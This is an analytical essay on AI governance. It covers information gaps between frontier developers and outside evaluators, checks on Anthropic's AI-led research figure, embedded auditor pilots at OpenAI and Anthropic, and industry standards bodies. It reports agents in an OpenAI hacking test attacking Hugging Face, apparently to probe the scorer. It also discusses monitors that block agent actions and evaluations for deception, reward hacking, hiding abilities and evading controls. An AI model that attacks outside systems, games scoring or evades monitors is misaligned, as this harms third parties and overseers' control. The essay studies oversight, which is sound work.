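Researchers have been moving into industry for two decades. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* that about 21% of new AI PhDs went to companies in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. This movement may have slowed since. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* finds that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and that the additional graduates took jobs in academia.

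Experience of building the largest models is much scarcer outside industry. Of the 102 notable models that Stanford HAI counts for 2025, companies made 93 on their own and universities made two. Epoch AI compiles the list by judgement, so it is not a complete count. An outside body can recruit people who know how to test a model, but it will struggle to find anyone who has recently trained a frontier model and doesn't work for a developer.

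Developers also publish less about their results than they used to. They released 81 of those 102 models without training code, and only four with fully open training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the training time for several of the largest models. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score companies out of 100 on what they disclose, was 40 in December 2025, down from 58 a year earlier. The researchers had revised their criteria, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

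Access to the models themselves varies a great deal. The most common form of release in 2025, for 47 of the 102 models, let outsiders send a model requests through the developer's servers but not examine its weights. A few evaluators get much further. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, along with the raw reasoning that the models write out before they answer. That narrowed the gap for one organisation during a one-month assessment. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three more models, none of which it had released by early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

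Developers have far more computing power than outside experts, but this gap matters less for testing than for training. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. An evaluator can run tests with far less, but could not repeat a frontier training run to see whether a safeguard had made a difference. METR takes no payment for its work, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that developers give it access and tokens (units of model use), which it also uses for its own research. Outsiders can estimate how much computing power went into a model even if the developer won't disclose it, which helps explain why lawmakers have relied on training compute to decide which models to regulate.

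Incident records probably show the widest gap. Stanford HAI reports 362 documented AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. These include only public cases and cover AI of every kind. Anthropic uses a monitor to screen each action its internal agents are about to take. In August 2026 it analysed more than a billion of their decisions and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 actions in a month. Most were presumably harmless mistakes, and the total is not directly comparable with the 362. But an expert studying how agents misbehave would learn far more from those 21,000 records than from the public list. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that OpenAI promised in September to publish regular reports of unauthorised AI behaviour and disclosed six.

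### Checking a limit on automated research

Also in September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic published the figure to help the public follow what happens inside AI companies. Suppose an expert body then proposed that AI may lead no more than 25% of a developer's research until an independent evaluator has approved the safeguards. Anthropic would be over the limit at 26%, but a small error in that figure could mean it was actually within the limit.

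The word "leads" comes from an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 can do large parts of a task under close human direction, and at AL4, the "leads" level, it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. No work that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

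To calculate the share of its internal AI research and development led by Claude, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then researched how people and AI did the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

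The body would need to check the list of tasks before it looked at the grades, because the share of work that AI leads depends on how the work is divided and measured. If AI leads 26 of 100 tasks, and each of those takes an hour while each of the others takes five, AI leads only about 7% of the hours. If the company split every AI-led task in two, the share of tasks would rise to 41% without any change in the work. A fixed list of tasks would prevent this and let the body compare companies. Epoch AI has worked on such a list, because the categories in O\*NET, the American government's database of occupations, are too broad to show which parts of AI research have been automated.

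The grades are harder to check. Let p be the true share of tasks that AI leads, s the chance that the grader recognises such a task, and f the chance that it wrongly gives that label to another task. The measured share m is then:

m = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If s is 90% and f is 1%, a measured 26% implies a true share of about 28%, which is over the limit. If f is 5% instead, the true share is about 24.7%, which is within the limit.

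The February figure of below 1% suggests that f was very low at that time, provided Anthropic used the same grader, because a grader with an f of 5% would have produced a figure of about 5% even if AI had led nothing. But mistakes are easier to make now, because more than 90% of the work has reached AL3 or higher, and at least 64% of it is just below the "leads" level.

People could settle this by regrading a sample. As with the planted jobs in the monitoring test, 59 tasks that experts agree AI did not lead would rule out an f of 5%, if the grader got them all right. Ruling out 1% would take 299. The experts would need the original records, freedom to choose the tasks, and enough knowledge of frontier research to tell supervision from close direction. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic lists the lack of standard methods and the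 use of AI to judge AI's work among the difficulties. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that the company plans to let outside evaluators verify the figures and thinks other developers could produce the same index with their own data.

No outsider publishes an independent series of such figures. The closest is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a single study that measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving rather than how much of the work AI led. Over about 11 weeks, METR had access to internal data and scores for unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026),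 METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that figure very uncertain.

A limit on the share of AI-led work looks like the wrong rule, because a company could speed up a great deal while AI led little of the work. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they still used AI mainly as an assistant. A limit on speed would be closer to what people fear, but harder to apply. If a body allowed progress to be at most 1.8 times the old rate, METR's central estimate would be over the limit, but its interval includes values well below it. Counting only the acceleration due to AI would give about 1.7, which is under the limit. The figure in the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model is also 1.7, but it is lower than METR's central estimate because it left out the newest unreleased models. The result also depends on the baseline, and METR thought that progress from 2023 to 2025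 might have been unusually slow.

In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR could see much of the necessary evidence, but readers of its report cannot, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. This is a serious reason, since a safety report that sped up everyone's research would defeat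 its purpose. But a standards body choosing a number would still have to trust METR's conclusions without being able to check most of that evidence.

### The sceptic's argument

One could conclude from all this that outside experts should not try to set standards for frontier AI. The argument runs as follows:

1. A sound standard requires detailed knowledge of what frontier models can do and how developers build and control them.
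2. Only the developers have that knowledge.
3. They share it selectively.
4. An outside body therefore cannot set a sound standard.

Ball similarly argues that regulators find it hard not to defer to companies that know much more than they do. The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the claim that only developers have the knowledge is too strong.

Government institutes have some of this knowledge. Ball, who argues against a central AI regulator, conceded in 2025 that the British and American institutes had, by most accounts, hired capable staff. But their tests of unreleased models mostly show how a nearly finished model behaves. The institutes learn much less about how a developer trained the model or what its AI agents do inside the company.

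Outsiders can also study open-weight models, which anyone can download, inspect and retrain. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best ones were about four months behind the frontier. If that lag applied to METR's time horizon, which doubles about every three months, the best open model could complete tasks roughly 40% as long as those the best released model can complete. That is close enough for outsiders to work out whether a monitoring method can be fooled, or how a model behaves when it recognises a test.

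The best open model is too far behind the newest closed models to be used to set a threshold for them, and the gap may be growing. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that in the Arena ranking, where people vote between two models' answers, the top closed model led the top open one by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. The ranking also leaves out models that developers have not released. If a company's best internal model were three months ahead of its public one, the open model would be seven months behind the internal model and could complete tasks only a fifth as long.

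Researchers who leave companies take knowledge with them, including which tests are easy to game and which safety rules people ignore under pressure. But confidentiality agreements may limit what they can say, and their knowledge of capabilities quickly goes out of date. Public resignations are also better at raising alarm than at supplying data. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". This accusation may be a reason to want a standard, but it does not help anyone set the standard's numerical limits.

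The best evidence for the sceptic is that capable outsiders misjudged the acceleration at Anthropic before they saw the data. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected the acceleration to be substantial, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. They were skilled and had years of experience with frontier models, but they lacked the unpublished results, and METR changed its mind when it obtained them. The second premise is therefore nearly right that outsiders lack current data, though it is wrong that they lack ability.

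The premise that developers share information selectively has better support. In its February risk report, Anthropic judged the risk from automated research to be very low, largely because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that this finding relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all 16 had agreed, as many as 17% of their colleagues might have disagreed. In its May 2026 review, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One objection was that AI could speed up research considerably long before it could replace a researcher, and METR later found roughly this. Anthropic published another risk report in August. After reading both the public and private versions, METR found that the public one "overall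 understates" the acceleration.

These episodes do not show that Anthropic set out to mislead anyone. It invited METR in, and METR was free to publish conclusions that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. In the exercise with four developers earlier in the year, METR reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Developers can evidently share a good deal, but they decide whether to do so, which is a problem for a standards body.

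### How much a body needs to know

The weakest part of the argument is its first premise, because different standards require very different amounts of knowledge.

| Requirement | What its authors need to know | Who knows it now |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical capability threshold | How the score relates to harm, how large the test's errors are, and what unreleased models score | Mostly developers, and a few evaluators for short periods |
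| Disclosure of a stated measure | What the measure means and whether a company can produce it | Anyone who has read what developers already publish |
| Incident reporting | Which events matter, how often they occur, and who can act on a report | Outsiders for the definitions; developers for the frequencies |
| Access for auditors | Which records and systems exist, and which of them an auditor would use | Developers, and evaluators who have worked inside a company |

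The sceptic is largely right about numerical thresholds. A body would need many internal facts to defend a limit of 25%, and more to defend a limit on speed. Even a company's own threshold can be hard to apply without such facts. Based on her colleagues' report and Anthropic's safety framework, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

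A standards body needs to know much less to write a disclosure rule. It could require every frontier developer to report the share of its research that AI leads, using a common list of tasks, and to let an outsider regrade a sample. The body would not need to know beforehand what that share is or what share would be dangerous. Anthropic has already produced this figure, which makes it difficult for a competitor to claim that the work is impossible.

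An outside body can define an incident, as the American centre CAISSI has done, and set a deadline for reporting it. But a rule that covered every blocked action would have required more than 21,000 reports from Anthropic in August alone, more than any regulator could read. The company's second monitoring system, which reviews what agents have already done, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and passes around 50 of the most serious to people. A regulator could handle 50 reports a week. Without Anthropic's figures, however, an outside body could not have known where to set the reporting threshold, and other developers' figures may be quite different.

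These rules are easier to write than to check. An outsider can't tell from a company's report whether it left out an incident, so a reporting rule works properly only if somebody can inspect the underlying logs. That is a reason to write the requirements on disclosure, incidents and access together, and before the numerical limits. A year of comparable reports from several developers would give experts some of the evidence they now lack for choosing a threshold. But a year is a long time to wait when Claude's share of Anthropic's research went from under 1% to 26% in six months.

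## Giving outside experts access to what developers know

Developers can give outsiders access ranging from an ordinary user account to a place to work in the company's office, and the right amount depends on what the outsider wants to check. Constantin reports that OpenAI uses "safety claim" to mean a specific assertion about a model's safety that evidence can test. A "safety case" combines such claims into an argument that the company manages the risks of some activity adequately. An ordinary customer could test the claim that a model refuses to help with cyberattacks, but testing the claim that its training never rewarded deception would require records that only the company has.

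### What each kind of access can settle

The table starts with what anyone can get and ends with what an employee has.

| Access | A claim that it lets an evaluator check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The released model, as customers use it | The model refuses dangerous requests | Whether it could have helped if it had not refused |
| A version without safeguards, plus its raw reasoning | The model lacks a dangerous ability | Whether it recognised the test and held back |
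| The model's internals, meaning its weights and the calculations they produce | The model does not hide its abilities during tests | How far to trust young methods of reading internals |
| Training records and earlier checkpoints | Training did not reward deception | What the model did once people began using it |
| Logs of internal use and of the company's monitors | No model has tried to evade its controls inside the company | Whatever the logs failed to capture |
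| Staff and internal messages | The company followed its own safety rules | Whatever people chose not to say or write down |

In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), and the raw reasoning, according to METR (2026). METR could therefore study both what the model was able to do and which requests it would refuse.

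The British institute, AISI, however, could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards, but tests of an earlier version were little help in checking that change.

Apollo Research argued in September that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every deployment. Even perfect tests of the model would miss part of the danger, because they would not reveal those procedures.

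The time an evaluator gets also matters, because a company can prepare for a short visit. An evaluator who sees everything for two days may deserve less trust than one who sees half as much for a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusions. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking designed to withstand deception. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), this was the founding framework of AVERI, an institute launched in January by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, who had 47 co-authors on the paper.

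### What OpenAI's records revealed about the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test in July 2026, the company let three outsiders from non-profits investigate, two from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research. They initially had two days on site, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

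METR published the results in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scoring worked, rather than stealing the answers.

Hugging Face could detect an intruder from its own systems, but it could not have seen the 500 or so agents that took no part, or read the others' reasoning. Someone writing a standard would want both kinds of information. Guarding the answers better is the obvious remedy if agents attack to steal them, but it would do little about agents that attack because they are curious about the scorer.

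The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. To read them all in six eight-hour days, each of the three investigators would have had to read about eight a minute. Instead, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged in their report had "significantly worse judgment and reliability" than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote that these agents' output often missed key details or was wrong or overconfident. Such errors probably affect the count of participants less than the conclusion about motive, because an investigator can check a count against a sample but has to interpret a motive.

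### OpenAI's four pilots

The programme OpenAI announced in November gives outsiders more time and lets them look before anything has gone wrong. Each of the four organisations has different terms.

A team of six from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors. They will ask whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI promised selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints and data, records of flagged behaviour, and conversations with researchers for the first stage.

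Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. The rule on information from conversations is stricter. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Otherwise, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

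Transluce will have six weeks from early December to assess how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have access to a handful of models and their raw reasoning, a selection of internal tests, many transcripts and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. They can request more access, and will report publicly what access OpenAI granted or refused.

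At least one of those models is for internal use only, and the agreement forbids Transluce from publishing results about it. This is the worst of the published terms, because the main reason to embed evaluators is that models can do harm before release, and the public will not learn what Transluce finds at that stage. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce can also approach about disputes.

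METR's main assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, and can set its own priorities within the run. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitors. In October, METR had proposed a broader arrangement, ideally with access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope was "less expansive".

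Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he is probably right. The work may well make the models safer, but it is strange to list it as an independent assessment.

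### What the critics wanted

Critics also objected to the limits on whom the assessors may talk to, in addition to the narrow scopes and the lack of Slack access. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, Boise State Public Radio reports. An employee worried about a safety failure would presumably be less candid with OpenAI involved.

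Tomek Korbak raised a broader objection, arguing that embedded auditing will achieve its aims only if auditors get an employee's access instead of being "hired to do a specific job". He had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the people investigating the July attack, and was one of three safety employees the company later fired. He may hold a grudge, but few people know better what the earlier investigators needed.

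OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, that they have a way to get informal information confirmed, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce's staff also need OpenAI's approval, on grounds of security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which seems reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models. Choosing which employees may talk to them is harder to defend on the same grounds, since the employees already know the confidential information.

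Whether the restrictions are acceptable depends on what the evaluators are meant to do. A team checking a stated claim, as in Apollo's question about training incentives, mainly needs the relevant records, and OpenAI has promised many of them. But to find a problem that nobody has thought of, a team needs gossip, stray messages and people who volunteer that something is odd. OpenAI wrote in its September document that access should help assessors identify risks the company had missed, and the pilots fall short of that goal.

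The pilots are still better than what came before. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post. Mowshowitz thinks the pilots break Altman's promise, but he is still glad of them because nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit credible evaluators.

### What Anthropic gives METR

Anthropic had announced its own arrangement a month earlier, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

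METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thought a removal was justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-level system with METR alone at the top. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can still publish freely. Evaluators at the bottom level, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

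These terms are much better than OpenAI's, though most of the public description of them comes from Anthropic. Anthropic also heavily redacted METR's October study, which shows that readers may see much less than the evaluator does.

### Measured against the evaluators' own conditions

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Several of the letter's five conditions combine different demands, so the table splits them up. "Unknown" means that the published accounts are inconclusive.

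| Condition | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| No ownership by developers, other significant business with them, or pay that depends on findings | Unknown: Transluce takes no payment, but Goodfire's work resembles a contract | Met for METR; unknown for Accenture |
| Several organisations covering a range of risks | Unmet so far: four organisations, all on alignment and safeguards | Unknown: several evaluators, but only METR has employee-like access |
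| Openness about access and terms | Met for Apollo and Transluce; unknown for the others | Met for METR |
| Publication, with redactions only for listed reasons | Unmet: Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models | Unmet, narrowly: legal privilege is not among the Forum's reasons |
| Direct communication with the board | Met for Transluce; unknown for the others | Unknown |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Unknown | Unknown |
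| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Unmet: Transluce says its access is not comparable | Met for METR, on Anthropic's account |
| Candid one-to-one talks with relevant staff | Unmet for Apollo, which needs approval for some conversations | Met for METR, on Anthropic's account |

Evaluators wrote many of these conditions for themselves, and would gain access and funding if companies accepted them. They have also been willing to accept weaker terms. Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed the letter in a personal capacity, and eight weeks later Transluce announced a pilot that does not meet the letter's conditions. This is understandable, because an evaluator that holds out for better terms may get no access while a less demanding one takes its place. But the conditions do not yet constrain developers, because even their supporters will waive them.

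The Forum's AEF-1 standard may prove more useful for now. It defines operating terms for outside evaluations, and the Forum names Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters. Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. If every evaluator did so, readers could at least see whether a finding came from six weeks with selected files or from months with an employee's laptop.

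### Secrets, money and the right to end access

Developers have good reasons to limit access. An evaluator's laptop could be stolen, and outside testing can go wrong. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, one of its testing partners, had misconfigured an environment so that models in a test meant to be isolated could reach the public internet. Evaluators reduce both risks by working on site with the company's devices, as Transluce and METR will.

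Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its model to pass. MINT Research describes methods that hide the questions from the developer. Google DeepMind researchers wrote of one such method that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". In another trial, on a biosecurity test, the secure computation took just over a minute. Such methods could settle many disputes about testing a finished model, but they cannot replace interviews with the developer's engineers.

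If the company pays the evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to please it. *Frontier AI Auditing* devotes an appendix to this problem. Otherwise someone else has to pay, and donors may not want to fund teams inside every developer indefinitely. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. OpenAI also has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods.

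Other ties can matter as much as fees. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, but one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, announced a multi-year commercial partnership with it in December 2025. That partnership seems to conflict with the Forum's rule against other significant business. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which is some evidence of Goodfire's independence.

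An unpaid evaluator still depends on the developer for access. Transluce's six weeks will end in January. Transluce and OpenAI plan a deeper assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce may be writing its conclusions about OpenAI while negotiating with OpenAI over what it may see next. Even an honest evaluator in that position might hesitate to include a borderline criticism.

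Anthropic compares its arrangement to the practice of stationing government inspectors permanently inside large banks. The arrangement is weaker than that, because a bank cannot dismiss its inspectors. Both developers invited their evaluators, and only a contract or a law could stop them from withdrawing the invitation, but the White House Accord is neither.

### Why access does not produce a standard

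Even if all these evaluators get everything they ask for, by spring 2027 there could be half a dozen good reports on two companies and no standard for a third company to follow.

The reports would be hard to compare because the evaluators are asking different questions. Even when they ask the same question, comparing their results can be misleading. Suppose one team plants 100 unauthorised jobs and the company's monitor misses four, while a team at another company plants 50 and the monitor there misses five. The miss rates are 4% and 10%, but the second monitor may be worse, or the second team may have hidden its jobs more skilfully. Only testing both monitors on the same jobs, which the developers had not seen, could separate the two explanations. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly said of Anthropic's announcement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter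 alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR has come closest to a common exercise, with its review of four developers in early 2026. It also now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a few people at METR may soon know more than anyone at either company about how the two companies' safeguards compare. Confidentiality terms will presumably stop them from disclosing much of this.

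Findings must also reach somebody who can generalise from them. The committee that will receive Transluce's full report can tell OpenAI to change its practices, but it is responsible for only one company. The public will see several companies' reports, but with the confidential parts removed. A government institute or the EU's Scientific Panel could combine unredacted findings from all the companies and report, for instance, that monitors built in a certain way keep missing the same kind of job. A standard could then forbid that design without naming the developer that used it, although people would guess because there are so few frontier developers.

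Developers have meanwhile been writing about how outsiders should assess them. OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) in May, hoping to inform "emerging standards". Six months later, the company told reporters that embedded evaluations had no standards. The playbook's advice may be sound, since OpenAI has worked with many evaluators. But OpenAI was slow to make binding commitments, and the contracts it then signed do not appear to send anyone's full findings to a public body. The talks with Transluce over the 2027 assessment would be an easy opportunity to add a clause requiring this.

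## Standards bodies run or staffed by the developers

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have been planning to set up a joint body to write safety standards for frontier AI. The plan is appealing because they already have most of the knowledge that a standard needs. The danger is capture, meaning that the companies the body is meant to judge could steer its standards towards their own interests. Developers have shared an association since 2023, and its work gives some idea of what they can agree on by themselves.

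### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It is a non-profit trade association funded by its members' fees. The founders and several philanthropists put more than $10 million into a fund for outside safety research. In March 2025 the members agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities found in their models.

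The Forum's technical reports from 2025 cover tests for dangerous capabilities, ways to classify risks and set thresholds, safeguards, and the uses of outside assessment. They have settled a fair amount of vocabulary and a rough order of work, in which a company chooses the risks, decides what level of ability would be alarming, tests for it, and adds safeguards before a model reaches that level. A new developer could save months by reading them. But they leave each company to set its own thresholds, and the UN's scientific panel found in July 2026 that every developer still did so.

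One would expect a trade association to agree on a shared vocabulary more readily than on a shared limit. A vocabulary requires almost nothing of the members, but a limit would first bind the company closest to it, and that company could stop paying its fees.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordination in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited people familiar with the matter who said the companies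 hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

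No established news outlet appears to have reported a launch by early December 2026. One aggregator site claimed in October that the Authority had formally started, but no other source seems to have reported this.

The reported model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by the industry that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them and punishes those that break the rules. It took its present form in 2007, but its powers go back to a 1938 statute that let brokers regulate themselves under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

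| | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal statute | None |
| Who has to belong | Nearly every firm that trades securities with the public | Nobody |
| Who approves the rules | The SEC, usually after public comment | Presumably the Authority itself |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion from the business | Not yet described |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then to a federal court | Not yet described |
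| Size | More than 3,000 firms | Three founders |

The comparison with FINRA fails on enforcement, where it would be most useful. A brokerage obeys FINRA because it cannot deal with the public if FINRA expels it, and FINRA, with 3,000 member firms, depends little on any one of them. If the Authority expelled OpenAI, OpenAI could go on training models, and the Authority would lose a third of its founders and perhaps a third of its budget.

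American courts have also been uneasy about letting a private body use such power alone. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution probably doesn't allow a private organisation to put a firm out of business without government review. A purely voluntary Authority would avoid that problem only because it would have no such power.

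FINRA operates under a statute and the SEC's supervision, but it and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, and the SEC missed it too. A statute and a supervisor may therefore not be enough for frontier AI either, and the companies are proposing to start without them.

### A framework for models that anyone can download

Z.AI, a Chinese developer with roots in Tsinghua University, wrote its risk framework with an outside organization rather than with rival developers. It published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) in November 2026 with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Five of the eight named contributors come from Concordia and three from Z.AI. The framework adapts an earlier one by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Lab to open-weight models close to the frontier.

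Many of the earlier framework's rules assume that a developer can restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a model, which nobody can do once the weights are public. The new framework replaces the rules that depend on the developer's control across six stages (identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance). It keeps the earlier "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings. Its assessment of how near a model is to these lines covers where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do and how well society could cope.

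Tse and colleagues conclude that the warnings for an open-weight model should come earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that people make 1,000 attempts to misuse a model, and each attempt that gets past the safeguards has a 5% chance of causing harm. A closed developer that blocks 90% of attempts should expect 5 harmful outcomes from the 100 that get through. An open-weight developer blocks none, so to keep the expected number at 5, it could release only a model with a 0.5% chance of causing harm per attempt.

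The framework acknowledges facts that are awkward for Z.AI: attackers can remove safeguards, ordinary users can weaken them by accident while adapting a model on harmless data, and a corrected version helps only those who install it.

The framework is less convincing on loss of control. It keeps the earlier red lines for this risk but leaves it off the list of dangers that open release makes worse, because there is "no substantial evidence" that it does. Yet the framework also explains that developers cannot observe or recall a released model. If agents built on such a model began to act against their operators, it would surely matter that nobody could switch off every copy. The evidence may well be thin, and Tse and colleagues promise to add the risk if that changes. But the omission suits a company whose business depends on releasing weights, and other developers are free to ignore the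 framework.

### The case for private standards as a second-best choice

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) give the fullest defence of letting industry help draft standards. They admit that private standards fall short of an ideal system, which would be democratically accountable, expert, quick to adapt, specific and cheap to enforce. But no real institution can be all of these, they argue, because the procedures that make a body accountable also make it slow. They cite the economist Harold Demsetz, who called it a "nirvana" fallacy to reject an arrangement for falling short of an unattainable ideal. In their view, the fair comparison is with government regulation as it actually works.

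Mueller and Yoo think regulation compares badly. EU officials spent over a year drafting an AI law for systems with a single purpose, then had to overhaul it when ChatGPT appeared. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Within months, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched leading Western models with much less computation.

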